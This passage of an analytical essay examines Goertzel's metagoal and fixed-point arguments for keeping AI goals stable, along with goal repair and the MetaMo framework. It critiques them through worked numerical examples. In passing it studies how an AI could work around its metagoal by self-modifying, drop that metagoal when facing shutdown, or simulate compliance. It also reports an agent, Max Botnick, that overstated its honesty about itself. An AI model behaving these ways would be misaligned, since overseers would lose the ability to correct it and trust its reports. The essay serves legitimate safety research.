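d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y), where c < 1.

If the space of states has no gaps, the theorem guarantees that F leaves exactly one state unchanged, called the fixed point. Applying F repeatedly leads towards it from any starting state. For example, if someone lays a map of a town flat on one of the town's streets, exactly one point on the map is directly above the place it represents. To find it, they can pick any place in town, find it on the map, then do the same with the place directly beneath that spot, getting closer with each repetition.

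Real revisions also introduce errors. Let D be the distance between the system's goals and the goals its makers intended. If each step shrinks this distance by a factor c and then adds an error of at most e, then

Dₙ₊₁ ≤ cDₙ + e.

If a system starts with no deviation, its deviation after many steps is at most e + ce + c²e + …, which never exceeds e/(1 − c) when c is below 1. With c = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the limit is 0.1, even after a million steps. With c = 1 and the same e, nothing corrects the errors, and they could add up to 10 after 1,000 steps.

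This protection would be much better than making fewer revisions, which only delays the accumulation of errors. But it is very sensitive to the strength of the correction. If c is 0.99, the limit rises to 1, and if c is 0.999, it rises to 10. If c is 1.01, so that each step slightly magnifies the deviation, the total could exceed 20,000 after 1,000 steps.

### Why a stable goal may not be the original one

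The calculation assumes that the correction pulls the system towards the goals its makers intended. A contraction can also pull it somewhere else.

Suppose a number g represents how much weight a medical AI gives to patients' consent, and that each revision changes it according to

F(g) = 0.5g + 0.3.

If the weight starts at 1.0, it goes to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and eventually settles at 0.6. It stays there because half of 0.6, plus 0.3, is 0.6. Each change is half the size of the one before, so the AI obeys a metagoal with c = 0.9 at every step but still loses 40% of its concern for consent.

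An AI that starts with no concern for consent also ends up at 0.6, because a contraction leads to the same place from every starting point. If one contraction covered all possible goals, an AI that began by curing patients and one that began by making paperclips would end up with the same goals, regardless of what their makers originally wanted.

To preserve a weight of 1.0, the designers need a rule such as F(g) = 0.5g + 0.5, which has its fixed point at 1.0. Something has to keep pulling the goal back towards the original, which could be a stored copy of the goal, people who keep correcting the AI, or memories from which it can work the goal out again. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes a design that does this. An inner loop repeatedly shows the agent the original task description and checks for signs that it is straying. A separate outer loop revises the goal only if these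 corrections keep failing, and it can ask a human for help. Goertzel's rule for goal stability, by contrast, compares the present goals only with recent ones.

A contraction could also operate only near each possible goal, so that a medical AI returns to medicine and a paperclip maker returns to paperclips. This would resemble Loosemore's attractor. Goertzel listed multiple attractors as something that could make his argument fail, but an AI's original goal can affect its final goal only if there is more than one attractor.

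The argument has another gap. Two AIs with different goals could both keep those goals perfectly stable forever. The distance between the two AIs would then never shrink, so F would not be a contraction. Goertzel went from claiming that each system's goals change less and less to claiming that any two systems become more alike, which doesn't follow.

He claimed contraction only on average, which allows some steps to increase the deviation. For example, suppose 99% of steps shrink the deviation to 0.9 of its previous size, and the other 1% make it ten times as large. The system still contracts on average, by a factor of 0.991 per step. But a bad step would raise a deviation of 0.1 to 1.0, and the chance of at least one bad step in 100 is 63%. If the AI did something irreversible soon after that, the correction would come too late.

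### When the metagoal and the measure can change

Goertzel expected a more intelligent AGI to find better ways of comparing goals, so he wanted it to be able to improve the metagoal and the measure too. In the second version, changes to the metagoal must shrink in the same way as changes to the goals. He argued that this strengthens the case for stability, because the principle that protects the goals also becomes more stable.

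The metagoal might instead become more stable and less useful. Suppose it starts with c = 0.9, and successive revisions raise c to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.9875. Each revision is half the size of the previous one, so all of them satisfy the rule. With errors of 0.01 per step, the limit on deviation doubles each time, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If the revisions continue this way, c approaches 1 and the limit grows without bound.

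The third version makes it harder to tell whether drift has happened. If the medical AI gradually gives consent less weight when comparing two sets of goals, it will count a large change in its attitude to consent as a small one. The AI could then treat patients against their will and correctly report that, by its current measure, its goals had hardly changed.

Goertzel responded by imagining a fixed "super-metric" covering goals, metagoals and measures together. If the combination contracts under this super-metric, all its parts converge. He presented the super-metric as a tool for people analysing the AI, which would use its own measure instead. The proof would therefore need to show that changes small by the AI's measure are also small by the super-metric. Goertzel assumed something like this and acknowledged that changes to the measure could break the argument if they didn't shrink quickly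 enough.

### What Schauder's theorem adds

Goertzel called the contraction rules "blunt instruments" and thought that they would eventually constrain an advanced AGI too much. For moderated goal evolution, he also used Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point without requiring states to move closer together. It applies to a rule F that takes every state in some set to a state in the same set, provided that three conditions hold:

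- F is continuous, so small enough changes to a state have only small effects on the result.
- The set is convex, so a weighted average of any two states in it is also in it.
- The set is compact, which roughly means that a finite list of sample states can come as close as desired to every state in it.

Brouwer's theorem gives the same result for spaces with finitely many dimensions. Schauder's theorem extends it to spaces with infinitely many. Goertzel wanted this extension because he represents an AI by the probabilities of all its possible states.

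The theorem covers many systems that do not contract, but its guarantee is weaker for them. For example, the rule F(x) = 1 − x, for numbers between 0 and 1, has a fixed point at 0.5, but a system that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and never settles. Another rule might have many fixed points, and we can't tell from the theorem which one, if any, a system will reach.

It also gives no general method for finding one. For example, a rule might leave every number between 0.2 and 0.8 almost where it was. If it moves them all up very slightly, its only fixed point may be just above 0.8, but if it moves them down very slightly, the fixed point may be just below 0.2. However precisely someone measures the rule, the remaining uncertainty could be large enough that they can't tell which way it moves the numbers. Goertzel noted that no universal algorithm can find the fixed points these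 theorems guarantee.

An algorithm can look for an approximate fixed point, a state that F moves by less than some chosen amount. Goertzel described one that tests a grid of possible states, then searches the most promising areas more finely. The computation required quickly becomes very large. A grid with ten values for each of 20 features has 10²⁰ points, and each test might mean simulating a different version of the AI. He suggested using machine learning to guess where to look. Even so, he thought the approach would mainly suit AIs with enormous computing resources, which he didn't expect the first AGIs to have.

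A system can also drift steadily while staying at an approximate fixed point. Suppose a rule adds 0.001 to a number at each step until the number reaches 1. A system at 0.2 moves by only 0.001, so it is at an approximate fixed point if the tolerance is 0.01, but after 800 steps it will be at 1.

Even an exact fixed point may not mean a stable goal, because Goertzel applied the theorem to probabilities. An AI that tossed a coin every week to choose between curing patients and proving theorems would always have a 50% chance of pursuing each, even though its goal often changed. Goertzel's cap on how much the goals can change in each period would rule this out, so the protection comes from the cap, and the theorem adds little.

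Goertzel pointed out that restrictions on an AI's hardware could make the set of its possible states compact. A compact set can still contain terrible goals, because the same hardware that runs a medical AI could run one that makes paperclips.

Goertzel thought this approach had the useful side effect of encouraging the AI to understand itself, since it has a reason to stay simple enough to search through possible changes to itself. The contraction rules give it a weaker reason. Self-understanding might help the AI notice drift, but a mind that seems simple to a superintelligence could still be much too complicated for people to check.

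### Goertzel's doubts about his argument

Goertzel wrote that the paper's proofs were "roughly sketched" and nowhere near fully rigorous, and that nobody would fully solve the problem in any general and realistic way. He wanted metagoals to make good outcomes more likely, not to guarantee them. He reported no experiments and ended the paper by calling for some.

He also listed seven ways the contraction argument could fail. The AI might spend too little effort on the metagoal, or its surroundings might disturb its goals faster than it can correct them. Other failures are mathematical, such as using a measure that ignores an important difference between goals.

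The last item is the most awkward. In it, the AI eventually works around the metagoal through continued learning and self-modification, which is the same problem Goertzel raised against unchangeable parts. Integrating the metagoal closely with the rest of the AI might make this less likely, but he didn't show that it would. If an AI could evade a fixed Goal Evaluator, it might also be able to reinterpret a metagoal, which would be easier to change.

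Goertzel expected real AGIs to combine several metagoals. In his example, an AGI would let its goals evolve under normal conditions and fall back on goal stability when evolution seemed too difficult to control. If it had been failing badly at its goals for a long time, it would lean towards changing them even when the usual conditions for doing so weren't met. If it could neither survive nor grow under either metagoal, it could set both aside and try "more adventurous self-modification".

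These exceptions would make the AI more adaptable, but they would also remove the protection when it may matter most. A medical AI that kept failing to stop an epidemic would have a reason to adopt an easier goal, which is similar to the worry about self-modification that Everitt and colleagues described. An AI that people were about to shut down might conclude that it could not survive with its present metagoals, and the exception would then allow it to abandon them.

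### Repairing goals after damage

In 2026, Goertzel extended the idea from changes an AI chooses to those that happen to it, such as forgetting and damage. He asked what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states an AI's goal. He thought that in many current systems the goal would be gone. He said that an AI "possesses" a goal if its memories, habits and reasoning would rebuild the goal and let it control the AI's behaviour again.

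Goertzel imagined measuring how far an AI is from securely holding its goal. Damage and self-modification increase this distance, and repair reduces it. If repair consistently outpaces the other two, the total drift stays below a fixed limit. Otherwise, the AI can lose the goal entirely through steps that each look harmless.

This lets designers allow larger changes by spacing them further apart. For example, suppose a day of repair halves the reading on the dial. If an AI starts at zero and makes one change a day, each adding 0.2, the reading will never exceed 0.4. If it waits two days between changes, each can add 0.3 without exceeding the same limit. Individual changes no longer have to bring the AI closer to its goal, as long as it has enough time to recover between them. Goertzel credited the underlying result mainly to one of his AI agents.

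Repair also moves the AI back towards a particular goal, which the 2024 rule did not do. For example, an AI can rebuild its concern for consent from memories of patients who refused treatment and of what happened afterwards. But it could rebuild the wrong goal if those memories had changed too. Goertzel proposed checking that the repair rules produce the same value whatever order they run in. This check would detect some ambiguities, but not a set of memories that all support the same mistake.

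He also warned that an attacker could destroy a value without altering it directly, by depriving the repair process of computing resources. He proposed guaranteeing that process a minimum supply "from above", so that it wouldn't have to compete with the AI's other activities. This guarantee looks similar to the fixed parts he had rejected in 2024. If the AI can change the guarantee, a bad revision could switch off the repair, and if it can't, his earlier objections to fixed parts apply.

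This proposal is easy to test, unlike much of the earlier theory. Researchers could copy an AI into a sandbox, delete the statement of a goal and some of the supporting memories, and measure how long recovery takes. Goertzel wrote that his group could do this with its existing software and that experiments "will be done soon".

### Early systems and evidence

Goertzel and his colleagues have also built the contraction idea into MetaMo, a framework for AI motivation. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt it for a meditation companion and a research assistant. MetaMo's stability condition is

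d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε,

which allows for an error at each step, much like the earlier calculation. In their design, the agent moves only part of the way towards a new motivational state each time it updates. A drive to preserve itself makes these moves smaller, and a drive to grow makes them larger.

Small moves slow down a bad change without reversing it. An agent that moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the same bad target at each update will have gone 90% of the way after 22 updates. Mikeda and Goertzel describe their design as partly formalised and not a complete working system. They have not finished connecting its action scoring to MetaMo's contraction guarantee. They also warn that an agent might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a short project notice, links to code but gives no test results.

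An incident with one of Goertzel's agents shows how hard it may be for an AI to measure its own drift. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes Max Botnick, a self-modifying agent that runs on language models with an added symbolic memory. Max tried to record seven beliefs about itself honestly. It later reported that five were inflated and that it had noticed none of this until a colleague challenged it. In another message, Max said the colleague had caught two, so the numbers are unreliable.

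Max used the incident to criticise a paper on honesty that Goertzel had written with the help of language models. The paper assumed that an agent could detect its own dishonesty. Goertzel agreed and added a result showing that no finite penalty for dishonesty helps if the agent's checks never detect it. He concluded that audits must happen whether or not the agent senses a problem, and that some could come from outside the agent. A metagoal probably needs the same help, because an AI can't correct a change in its goals that it doesn't detect. This gives outside watchers a larger role than his 2024 paper suggested, although he had never claimed that watching was useless.

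The most relevant experiment let coding agents revise their own values, though it did not test Goertzel's metagoals. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares agents with different starting values on a programming benchmark, with ten runs for each variant. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was three times as large when the values were fixed as when the agents could rewrite them. According to a preliminary reading, the rewritten values had become longer and more specific to the task.

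This could be a sign of contraction, in which agents that start out different become more alike. If so, the task seems to have caused the change and made their original values matter less. But the experiment compared scores, and agents with quite different values can get similar scores. To test goal stability directly, researchers would have to measure how far each agent's values moved from where they started.
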